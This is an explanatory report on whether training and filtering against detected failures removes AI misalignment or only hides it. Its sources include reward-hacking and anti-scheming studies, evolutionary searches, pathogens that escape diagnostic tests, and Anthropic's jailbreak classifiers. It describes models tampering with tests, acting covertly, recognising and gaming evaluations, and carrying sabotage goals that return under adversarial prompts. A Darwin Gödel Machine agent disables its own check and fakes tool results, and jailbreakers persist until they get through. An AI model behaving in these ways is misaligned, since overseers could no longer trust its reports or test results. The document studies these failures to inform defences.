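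The chat training in the second stage carried over quite well to the coding context, reducing GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from a much higher level to 0.41%. The result was much worse when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good answers and the insecure code in one dataset. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22% of questions under the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix.

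One likely reason for the difference is that training on the mixed data kept reinforcing bad behaviour in one context and good behaviour in another, so the model could fit both by learning to tell the contexts apart. In the two-stage version, nothing reinforced the insecure code once chat training began. The most worrying failures for developers are therefore those that another part of training still rewards, as when a coding assistant learns to behave well in chats while still earning reward for tampering with tests.

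MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between contexts in a more realistic setting. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study, they took models that had learned to hack their rewards during reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned, then gave them standard safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original effect remained in some *agentic* tests, where the model carries out tasks instead of answering questions.

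The models still showed the same general sort of misalignment in a setting that the training prompts did not cover, and no secret phrase was needed to trigger it. The safety training had apparently taught them how to behave in a conversation, so a developer who tested them only in conversation would have seen no misalignment.

Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. Developers add an instruction during training that tells the model the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, for instance that it may hack the reward. This cut the misalignment by 75% to 90%. The model still learns to hack, but hacking with permission is less likely to teach it to defy its developers in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain that the instruction breaks an association between hacking and misalignment that models pick up from their earliest training. They say that Anthropic has begun using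 the method to train Claude.

One weakness of inoculation is that the instruction can become a trigger for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give false answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. When they then asked GPT-4.1 unrelated questions under the same prompt, its answers were misaligned 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training data and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written its own. With the self-written data, prompts that only resembled the original one, or said the opposite, produced no misaligned answers. In a similar test, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers without reasoning and 3.1% after training on answers with it.

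Anthropic's reinforcement learning had both of the features that helped, since the models wrote their own answers and reasoned first. That may be why inoculation worked so well there. MacDiarmid and colleagues also added the permissive instruction to old transcripts and trained on those, but misalignment persisted, especially in agentic tests.

### When a model recognises the test

Agentic tests can have the opposite problem, because a capable model may notice it is being tested and behave better than it would otherwise. OpenAI and Apollo Research had this problem in September 2025, when they tried to train *scheming* out of two of OpenAI's reasoning models. Since the models were not yet capable of elaborate schemes, the researchers measured *covert actions*, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately doing badly on a test.

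According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, researchers for OpenAI and Apollo wrote a specification that forbade covert actions and called for openness, then trained the models to recall it and reason about it before acting. The training therefore aimed at the general rule from the start, rather than only penalising collected failures. Across 26 kinds of test, covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests lay outside the training distribution, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, so the models had learned more than the particular cases used in training.

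But the new situations were all still tests, and the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions rose when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and fell when they added some. The training had also made such remarks more explicit, so part of the improvement could come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

A short calculation limits how large that part can be. Let a be the share of tests that the model recognises:

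covert-action rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose the training changed only a. Because recognition lowers the rate, o3 must have acted covertly in at least 13.0% of the tests it did not recognise. To bring the overall rate down to 0.4%, a would have to reach at least

1 − 0.4/13.0 = 97%

So recognising tests could account for the whole improvement only if o3 recognised nearly all of them after training. If it recognised half and behaved perfectly on those, it would still have acted covertly in only 0.8% of the rest, a large improvement that recognition would not explain. This calculation assumes that the tests were equally tempting, and the result could differ if o3 recognised mainly the most tempting ones.

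Counting the remarks in a model's reasoning gives only a lower estimate of *a*, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites a case from Anthropic's training of Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

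eWeek's *AI Might 'Scheme' Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* quotes OpenAI's own statement of the difficulty. A method that reduces scheming may truly remove it or may teach the model to hide it better, and "Both outcomes look the same from the outside". This is too pessimistic if testers can change what the model believes about its situation, as the edits to the reasoning did. It is accurate for a developer who only counts failures.

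Two further experiments in the same project tested how robust the improvement was. In one, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a future system. The anti-scheming training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought the sabotage back. In the other, they took a model that had been through the safety training and trained it further for performance alone. The Decoder reports that deceptive actions increased again and that the model referred to the specification less often. Both results look more like a suppressed backdoor than a removed one, though neither shows how often the sabotage would return if no one tried to provoke it.

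### Models that follow the grader

A model could also pass every test because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards. It would not need to recognise tests, since it would treat every task as graded. The o3 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI measured this tendency by changing what the model believed about its grader.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version of o3 on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy read the reverse. They then gave both a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can complete the work only by using it. These are the rates at which the models broke the promise:

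| Version of o3 | Grader thought to reward finishing | Grader thought to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column follows from the other two. Changing the belief about the grader doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which gave the models an incentive to falsify a report. The researchers also tested conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, over coding style. The effect of beliefs about these authorities changed much less over the run, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everything they had read.

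When the two versions believed that honesty was rewarded, the late one looked more honest than the early one. So an ordinary honesty test could have ranked them in the wrong order if the late version assumed that the test rewarded honesty.

This run included no safety training, so it provides no evidence that adversarial training made o3 follow its grader. But if a developer uses adversarial training to penalise broken promises in a model that already follows its grader, the model may learn only that this grader penalises them, and keep its habit of doing what graders reward. That habit is hard to train away, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns the same reward as one that is honest for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* finds preliminary support for this worry in the anti-scheming project, where training generalised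 significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

The trend comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and it did not appear in the similar test on Olmo 3 described earlier. The researchers also had to refine their documents many times before the models acted on them, so a negative result on another model would be hard to interpret. Still, unlike a larger set of ordinary tests, the method separates two models that behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

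### Ten failures that training reduced

The strongest evidence that training on known failures can generalise comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The paper reported that AI agents had designed training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing a method, training the model for about half an hour and comparing scores.

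Each method had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. The agents never saw the benchmarks' test questions, and a monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data. Another benchmark stayed hidden from the agents, to check whether the improvement extended beyond what they had optimised.

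| Failure | Share of the gap closed | What the hidden benchmark changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures in which reward conflicts with ethics |
| Deception | 82% | A different incentive to deceive |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% | An unseen type of disguise |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
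| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of the other tests |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same collection |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback from the user |

The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Each hidden benchmark tested the same type of failure in a new setting, but some settings were much closer to the original than others. New games from the same collection are a mild test, while moving from text that contains a hidden instruction to an agent with tools is a much harder one. This harder move resembles the one from chats to tasks in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, where safety training failed on the tasks.

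Chen and colleagues also audited the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios and questions another over several turns. The trained models did better on almost every failure and conversation length, as did larger models trained with the same methods. The audit is a more independent check than the hidden benchmarks, because the researchers had used the benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

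Much of the success may come from using varied benchmarks. When the agents optimised only one benchmark for a failure, the improvement did not generalise. A method can score well on a single benchmark by fixing particular cases, but one that scores well on several benchmarks with different formats and sources is more likely to have changed the underlying behaviour. This is consistent with the result on chat-only safety training, which covered many conversations but only one kind of setting.

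Training on each of the ten failures also made the models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. The researchers' check on general abilities did not flag these drops because each was within its margin of error. But a consistent drop across ten models is unlikely to be chance, and some of the apparent gain in safety may come from models becoming less willing or less able to follow instructions.

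Small models are also a favourable case because they are probably worse than o3 at recognising tests, so their results are weak evidence about whether a frontier model would learn the rule or learn to recognise when it is being tested. Chen and colleagues began to address that question by training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on data designed by another model, Claude Sonnet 5. They rejected any dataset that made the model more aware of being evaluated. The best remaining dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

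Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score in that experiment, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. The check for awareness is also a filter, so it can reject only the awareness it detects. The researchers also did not test whether any of the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that eroded the anti-scheming project's gains.

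## Culling in evolving populations, digital and biological

A detector can change a population without training anything, as long as the survivors reproduce. Their descendants inherit most of their traits and face the same detector, so small differences in survival compound over generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differences in fitness. None of these requires DNA, so evolving computer programs meet them, and a line of AI models could too.

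### How a small difference compounds

Suppose a population contains good candidates and one type of failure. In each generation a share s of each type survives the detector, and each survivor leaves r offspring of its own type on average. A type with N members therefore has N × s × r members in the next generation. Dividing the number of failures by the number of good candidates gives

new odds of failure = old odds × (s of failures × r of failures) / (s of good × r of good)

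Population size cancels out, so the result is the same if the population is capped. After t generations, the odds have been multiplied by this ratio to the power t.

Culling alone affects only s. If a detector flags 90% of visible failures, 1% of hidden failures and no good candidates, and all types reproduce equally well, the ratio of hidden to visible failures grows 9.9-fold each generation. The ratio of hidden failures to good candidates still falls, halving about every 69 generations. Hidden failures need some further advantage to become more common relative to good candidates.

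If a failure leaves 5% more offspring than a good candidate does, its fate depends on how often the detector flags it:

| Share of these failures flagged | Change in odds per generation | Generations from 1 in 1,000 to half the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 1.05 | 142 |
| 1% | × 1.0395 | 178 |
| 4% | × 1.008 | 867 |
| 5% | × 0.9975 | never |
| 90% | × 0.105 | never |

The figure of 178 is ln 999 / ln 1.0395, since a failure at 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999. The break-even detection rate is only 4.8%, so even a very poor detector can keep a failure with a small advantage from spreading, unless it misses that failure almost every time.

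Culling slows the failure in the table, which spreads fastest with no detector. But culling can also cause a hidden failure to take over by removing a competitor, an effect ecologists call competitive release. Suppose a visible failure also starts at 1 in 1,000 and leaves 10% more offspring than good candidates. Without a detector, the visible failure takes over and the hidden one never exceeds 2% of the population. With the detector, the visible failure disappears within a few generations, and the hidden one reaches half the population after about 178 generations.

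False alarms can also give hidden failures an advantage, as in reinforcement learning. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of good candidates but flags only 1% of hidden failures, the failures reach half the population in about 167 generations, even if they have no reproductive advantage.

The formula leaves out chance, which matters most while a type is rare. A single new mutant usually dies out even if it has an advantage. By a standard approximation in population genetics, its chance of becoming established is about twice its advantage, or roughly 8% here, so the same mutation would have to arise about a dozen times on average before it became established. Repeated best-of-n follows the same rule for odds but can work much faster.

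### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test

Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, saw a population evade a cull of this kind. The organisms were computer programs that copied themselves with occasional random mutations. Programs that performed certain tasks could run their own code faster, and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how the organisms evolved to withstand harmful mutations. Faster copying interfered with this, so he tried to prevent it from evolving.

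Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population's copying rate stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly everywhere else.

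Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the tasks that gave them speed at random, only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

Compounding helps explain why faster copying was worth a 50% risk of deletion. The system tested an organism when it mutated, so later copies without a new mutation weren't tested. The lineage therefore faced the risk once but benefited from faster copying in every generation. A lineage with a 5% advantage per generation needs about 14 generations to make up for losing half its members.

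The fix that worked was to track copying rates along each lineage in the normal environment and delete any organism as soon as it would have out-copied its ancestors. Ofria was then testing the organisms in the same environment where they competed.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection, traces the story to a 2001 study by Wilke and colleagues. Neither retelling includes rates or the number of generations the change took. Lehman and colleagues also chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often culling fails in this way.

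Another of their anecdotes is closer to the coding assistant that tampers with its tests. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, gave more offspring to programs whose output was closer to a stored target. One candidate deleted the files that held the targets, and the scoring code then gave full marks to every candidate, including those that were still broken. That one candidate had disabled the detector for the whole population. The formula above doesn't allow for this, because it treats each type's chance of survival as fixed.

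### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Random mutation gets past a detector only by chance, but in newer systems a language model writes the changes and can aim them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a population of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each agent is ordinary software built around a language model whose weights never change. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, the parent analyses records of its own performance and edits itself, and a benchmark measures the result. Agents with high scores or few children so far are more likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked. The system discards a new agent only if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code.

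In the main experiment, 80 rounds raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, from 20% to 50%. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to breed out a specific fault. When its input became very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of using its tools. Some of these results reported that tests had passed when the model had run none.

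Zhang and colleagues scored each agent on three tasks, with a maximum of 2 points. An agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding invented tool use, as judged by an automatic check. It could earn the second point only if the check found no invented tool use and the agent used real tools throughout. The researchers hid the check's code from the agents because agents cheated more often when they could see it.

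After 150 rounds, the best honest agent scored 1.67. It partly solved the problem, for instance by removing invented tool use from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had not solved the problem at all. Its code no longer supplied the evidence that the check relied on, although the instructions had forbidden that change.

The system selected for high scores, and the quickest way to get the top score was to disable the check. High scorers are more likely to become parents, so the cheating agent would also have tended to leave more descendants than the honest one. Zhang and colleagues caught the cheating by reading the agent's changes. A single run with three tasks per agent can't show how often this happens, but the cheating took only two modifications, far fewer than the 178 generations in the table.

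### Evolutionary search in 2026

Researchers now use similar searches to discover algorithms, and some have started to cull cheating programs. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) asked AI agents to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlap, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. Each agent improved a program from the existing population, and a separate agent then inspected the result. Programs it flagged for exploiting the scoring code could not become parents.

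The inspector flagged 7.8% of programs in one condition and 16.6% in another with the stronger of two models, and none with the weaker. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that culling becomes more necessary as models improve, though they compared only two models and ran each condition twice.

The benefit of culling is less clear. Without it, the stronger model's search recorded scores above 10 billion. The best genuine solutions score about 2.636, so some programs were certainly cheating. Yet when Ishibashi and colleagues ignored every score above 3, the best remaining result was 2.63599, which equalled the best result with culling. They had feared that cheating programs would dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. The inspections also used part of a fixed budget, so the searches with culling produced about a quarter fewer programs, with no offsetting benefit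 for the weaker model.

The study doesn't measure what the inspector missed. No program with an impossible score got past it, but one that cheated its way to a plausible score could have. The inspector also ran on the weaker model even when it was checking the stronger model's programs, which makes it more likely to miss cheating.

Filtering by score alone is an unreliable way to remove programs that cheat. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a search for cloud scheduling algorithms in which Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes wrote programs that looked for the scoring code and used it to pick their answers. The researchers found this by reading the programs. Genuine solutions scored about 0.01 at best and cheating ones typically scored above 0.015, so the researchers removed everything above 0.015 after the search. This limit keeps any cheating program that scores below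 it, and would also remove a real breakthrough that scored above it. Because the researchers applied it only after the search, it could not stop cheating programs from influencing later ones.

Dharna and colleagues describe two searches in which the population filled with entries that a language model had misjudged. ACES was meant to collect programming puzzles requiring many different combinations of skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills each one needed. When the search started from only three puzzles, it seemed to find puzzles for most of the combinations, but the labels were wrong and many of the puzzles were simple, unrelated scripts. Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely, and kept those that an automatic evaluator scored highly. Many of these prompts were kept because the evaluator had misclassified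 a safe response as unsafe, so they were useless as attacks.

Both teams solved the problem by changing the detector. The ACES team began showing the labeller only the code, and the Rainbow Teaming team replaced the score with a judge that compared responses with each other. Dharna and colleagues give no error rates for either search, before or after the change.

### A chlamydia variant that two tests missed

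Diagnostic tests have produced the same kind of selection in pathogens. In 2006, Swedish researchers discovered a variant of *Chlamydia trachomatis*, which causes the sexually transmitted infection chlamydia, that two common tests could not detect. The tests, made by Abbott and Roche, worked by copying a stretch of the bacterium's DNA where the variant had lost 377 letters. A third test, made by Becton Dickinson, used a different stretch and could still detect the variant.

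A positive test leads to treatment, which ends the infection, while a person with a false negative stays infectious. Swedish counties had chosen their tests before anyone knew of the chlamydia variant, which created a natural experiment. Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, used methods that could detect the variant to re-examine samples from 12 counties. The variant made up 20% to 64% of cases in the eight counties that had used the Abbott or Roche tests, and 7% to 19% in the four that had used Becton Dickinson's.

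The share of tests that came back positive in the first half of each year had already hinted at the problem:

| Test used in the county | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

The first row alone could be mistaken for success in controlling the disease. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 8,000 infections went undetected in 2006. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* reports that the problem was discovered in Halland County, where recorded cases had unexpectedly fallen by 25%. Researchers there ran a second test with a different target alongside their usual one, and 13% of the samples were positive only on the second test.

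In the terms used earlier, ordinary chlamydia is the visible failure, the variant is the hidden failure, and a person without chlamydia is the good candidate. The county comparison is therefore direct evidence that culling favours hidden failures over visible ones. The variant also increased in absolute numbers, because each missed infection could cause others. An output filter on an unchanged model doesn't cause this kind of growth, because a bad answer that gets past it doesn't produce more bad answers.

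However, the tests may not explain everything. The gap between the two groups of counties is only one percentage point at its narrowest, and the counties within each group differed widely. Dalarna had the highest share, at 64%, and some places there reached 78%. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the variant may have been in Dalarna longer than elsewhere, and they leave open the possibility that it had some other advantage over ordinary strains.

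*The Swedish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2011), a review, reports that later laboratory work found the variant only as fit as ordinary strains, which counts against an inherent advantage. It attributes the rapid spread to missed diagnoses and to the variant reaching a group in which infections pass quickly. Chance also affected where it spread, since the variant remained rare outside the Nordic countries even though the two tests were widely used.

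Sweden then changed its tests, and the variant declined. Between 2007 and 2015, its share fell from 56% to 6.5% in two counties that had used Roche's test, and from 19% to 5.2% in two that had used Becton Dickinson's. The two pairs converged, as expected once every county could detect the variant. But if the variant were treated as often as other strains and spread equally well, the odds formula predicts that its share would have stopped rising, not fallen almost everywhere. It fell even in counties whose test had never missed it, so something else must have contributed, such as a small disadvantage outside the laboratory or mixing with places where the variant was rare.

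Abbott and Roche redesigned their tests in 2008 to look for two stretches of DNA each, so that a variant would have to lose both to escape. If each loss occurred independently in one bacterium in a million, both would occur together in one in a trillion. This protection applies only to tests with a second target. In 2019, *The ‘Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis’ escaping detection* reported a different variant that escaped another manufacturer's test because of a single changed letter in its genetic sequence. Laboratories in Norway examined 97 samples on which that test disagreed with a related one, and 81 contained the new variant. These were suspicious samples, so the share among all infections may differ, but they came from five laboratories around the country. Two further variants escaped the same test.

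### Malaria parasites without the protein that tests detect

Most rapid tests in Africa for the deadliest malaria parasite, *Plasmodium falciparum*, detect a protein called HRP2 and also react to a similar one, HRP3. Some parasites have lost the genes for one or both. A patient whose parasites lack HRP2 may test negative, go untreated and pass the parasites on through mosquitoes.

*Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* examined 50 infected patients at two hospitals in Eritrea. Parasites without the HRP2 gene had infected 21 of 26 patients at one hospital and 10 of 24 at the other, and rapid tests based on HRP2 missed all of these infections. These patients had about as many parasites in their blood as the others, so losing the gene did not obviously weaken the parasites. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* surveyed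 12,572 people near Ethiopia's borders and estimated that the tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because of the missing gene.

The pattern of genetic differences suggests selection. In Ethiopia, a single version of the HRP2 deletion had recently spread in every region surveyed, while deletions of the HRP3 gene had arisen several times. The researchers propose that parasites lost HRP3 first, and that the test-and-treat policy then strongly favoured those that also lost HRP2. In Eritrea, parasites without HRP2 were less genetically diverse than others and formed two clusters.

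*Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found parasites without these genes in samples from before HRP2 tests became common, and deletions of HRP3 were already frequent. The tests therefore did not create the deletions, and something else must have made the loss of HRP3 common. The tests could still have selected for parasites with deletions, since selection would need some existing deletions to work on. But finding such parasites in a country that uses the tests is weak evidence that the tests made them common.

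Chance is another possibility. Eritrea had sharply reduced malaria over the previous decade, and when a population shrinks, a few related strains can become dominant by luck. The Eritrean evidence also lacks a comparison like Sweden's, between neighbouring counties that had used different tests over the same period.

Eritrea later switched to tests that don't depend on HRP2, and *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes* surveyed patients two years afterwards. It would be hard to show that the share of parasites lacking HRP2 had fallen by comparing such a survey with the original figures, which came from only 50 patients at two hospitals in one zone. The odds formula also gives no reason to expect a quick fall. Changing the test removes the advantage of lacking HRP2, but the share falls only if lacking the protein is a disadvantage, and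 the similar parasite counts in Eritrea suggest that any disadvantage is small.

### Weeds that resemble the crop

A farmer can also act as the detector. Barnyard grass grows in rice paddies, and where people weed by hand, some of it has come to look much like young rice, with upright stems instead of its usual spreading ones. The standard explanation is that weeders pull up the plants they can tell apart from rice, so those that resemble it survive to set seed. Biologists call this crop mimicry, or Vavilovian mimicry after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov. *Weed genomics*, a review, lists hand weeding, tillage and herbicides among the control measures that weeds have survived. *Echinochloa crus-galli genome analysis provides insight into its adaptation and invasiveness*, a study of barnyard grass, describes farm weeds as products of both natural selection and unintended selection by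 people.

A farmer who pulled up every plant that might be a weed would also destroy rice, so selection favours weeds that the farmer can't confidently tell from rice.

This case is weaker evidence about culling than the chlamydia case, because rice and barnyard grass grow in the same flooded, crowded fields, and those conditions might favour an upright shape in both. To separate the effect of weeding from that of field conditions, researchers would need to compare weeds from similar paddies with and without a history of hand weeding.

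### When AI models have descendants

If a developer filters one batch of AI models and releases a survivor, the effects of selection don't accumulate, because no later models descend from it. They can accumulate if the developer builds the next models from the survivors by training them further, using their outputs as training data, or reusing their training recipes. A hidden failure can then spread through successive models if they inherit it.

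Inheritance is probably much less reliable in AI models than in bacteria. When researchers passed traits from teacher to student models over several generations, the traits usually faded or held steady. If 4% of the offspring of models with the failure lost it in each generation, that would be enough to cancel the combined effect of a 5% advantage and a 1% detection rate. Training further from a surviving model's weights should preserve more of its traits than training a new model from the same recipe, so it is riskier.

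The number of generations differs even more. Over ten generations of models, the failure in the earlier example would grow only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000. For it to reach half the population in that time, its odds would have to double every generation. A developer who trains 20 models at a time would also have only a 2% chance of getting a failure that rare in the first batch.

Having only a small number of models brings a different risk, however. If the developer picks one survivor and builds everything on it, every later model inherits that survivor's traits, even those that gave it no advantage. The chance that a hidden failure spreads this way is the share of survivors that have it, which was one half in MacDermott's invented numbers.

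The comparison with biology is least reassuring about foresight, which bacteria and parasites lack. Their mutations arise without regard to the detector, and most bring no advantage. The language model that wrote the changes in the Darwin Gödel Machine could read instructions and records, and it needed two modifications to produce an agent with a perfect but false score. A capable model might also work out that it is being tested and change its behaviour, whereas Ofria's organisms evolved a similar response only over generations of selection, in a test that always looked the same. The slow spread shown in the table is therefore no guide to a search in which the candidates, or whatever writes them, can reason about the detector.

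Developers have foresight too, and can change the detector before a blind spot spreads. The researchers in Halland found their blind spot because a fall in positive results made them suspicious, and they retested the same samples using a different target. Whenever fewer models in a new generation fail, a developer could likewise run a different kind of detector on those that passed.

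## What developers report from deployed filters and from their own training runs

Users can adapt to a released AI model's filter much faster than bacteria adapt to a diagnostic test, because a blocked user can think about why and try again. Developers have published records of users adapting this way, and have disclosed training runs in which a model's written reasoning accidentally influenced its reward. Those runs are the closest thing to field evidence on training against a detector. Both kinds of record involve larger systems than most of the experiments, but few include a control group.

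### How Anthropic's filter works

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They worried most about *universal* jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell whether an answer is right.

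The filter consists of two fine-tuned language models. One checks the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as it is generated, estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if that likelihood crosses a threshold. Both learned from synthetic examples that another language model wrote by following a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list includes permitted kinds so that the filter learns not to block them.

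Anthropic first offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. In over 3,000 hours, 183 active participants failed to find one. Even the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten target questions across all their attempts. If an attacker needed a detailed answer for each step of a ten-step process, and had an independent 60% chance of getting each answer, they would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

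Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons that used less compute, with better training data and new thresholds. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of types left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Compute use rose by 23.7%.

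They also compared filtering with safety training, using a random tenth of the queries from the reward programme. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these queries, and a model with it to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The safety training was ordinary training to refuse harmful requests, so the comparison doesn't show what training against the same classifiers would have achieved.

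### A cheaper successor

The two classifiers shared a weakness because neither examined the prompt and the answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a single classifier that examines both. This classifier took 50% more compute to run, so in the final version a probe that needs less compute first checks every conversation, using the guarded model's own activations, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. It can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

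Paid testers attacked each design. The table counts serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
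| One classifier for both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version clearly costs less to run, and Anthropic estimates that it adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It is less certain that the final version is more robust. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have exposed 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so luck could explain the difference. The designs also guarded different models, and the testers' questions and rewards changed over time.

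Anthropic announced that refusals fell by 87%, comparing the new 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the original design as retested in 2026, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. All these figures are shares of total traffic, so they may include some correct refusals.

None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table. Experts outside the reward programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools, so whether a test finds any jailbreaks depends partly on who does the testing.

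The probe and the classifier worked better together than two classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of two classifiers, so one more often caught what the other missed. This suggests that a developer can make detectors more independent by reading a model's activations as well as its text. The benefit probably also depends on nobody training the guarded model against the probe, which is what Wong and colleagues did in their work.

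### Users who try again

The filter leaves the model as it was, but users who get blocked change their prompts. If each new attempt had an independent chance q of success, the chance of at least one success in m attempts would be

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, the rate from the automatic test of the 2025 filter, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 16 attempts and a 90% chance after 52. Real attackers do much worse, because similar attempts tend to fail for the same reason and a single harmful answer is far from a universal jailbreak.

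Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public test that shows the effect of persistence. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and over 300,000 chats trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer counted, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week.

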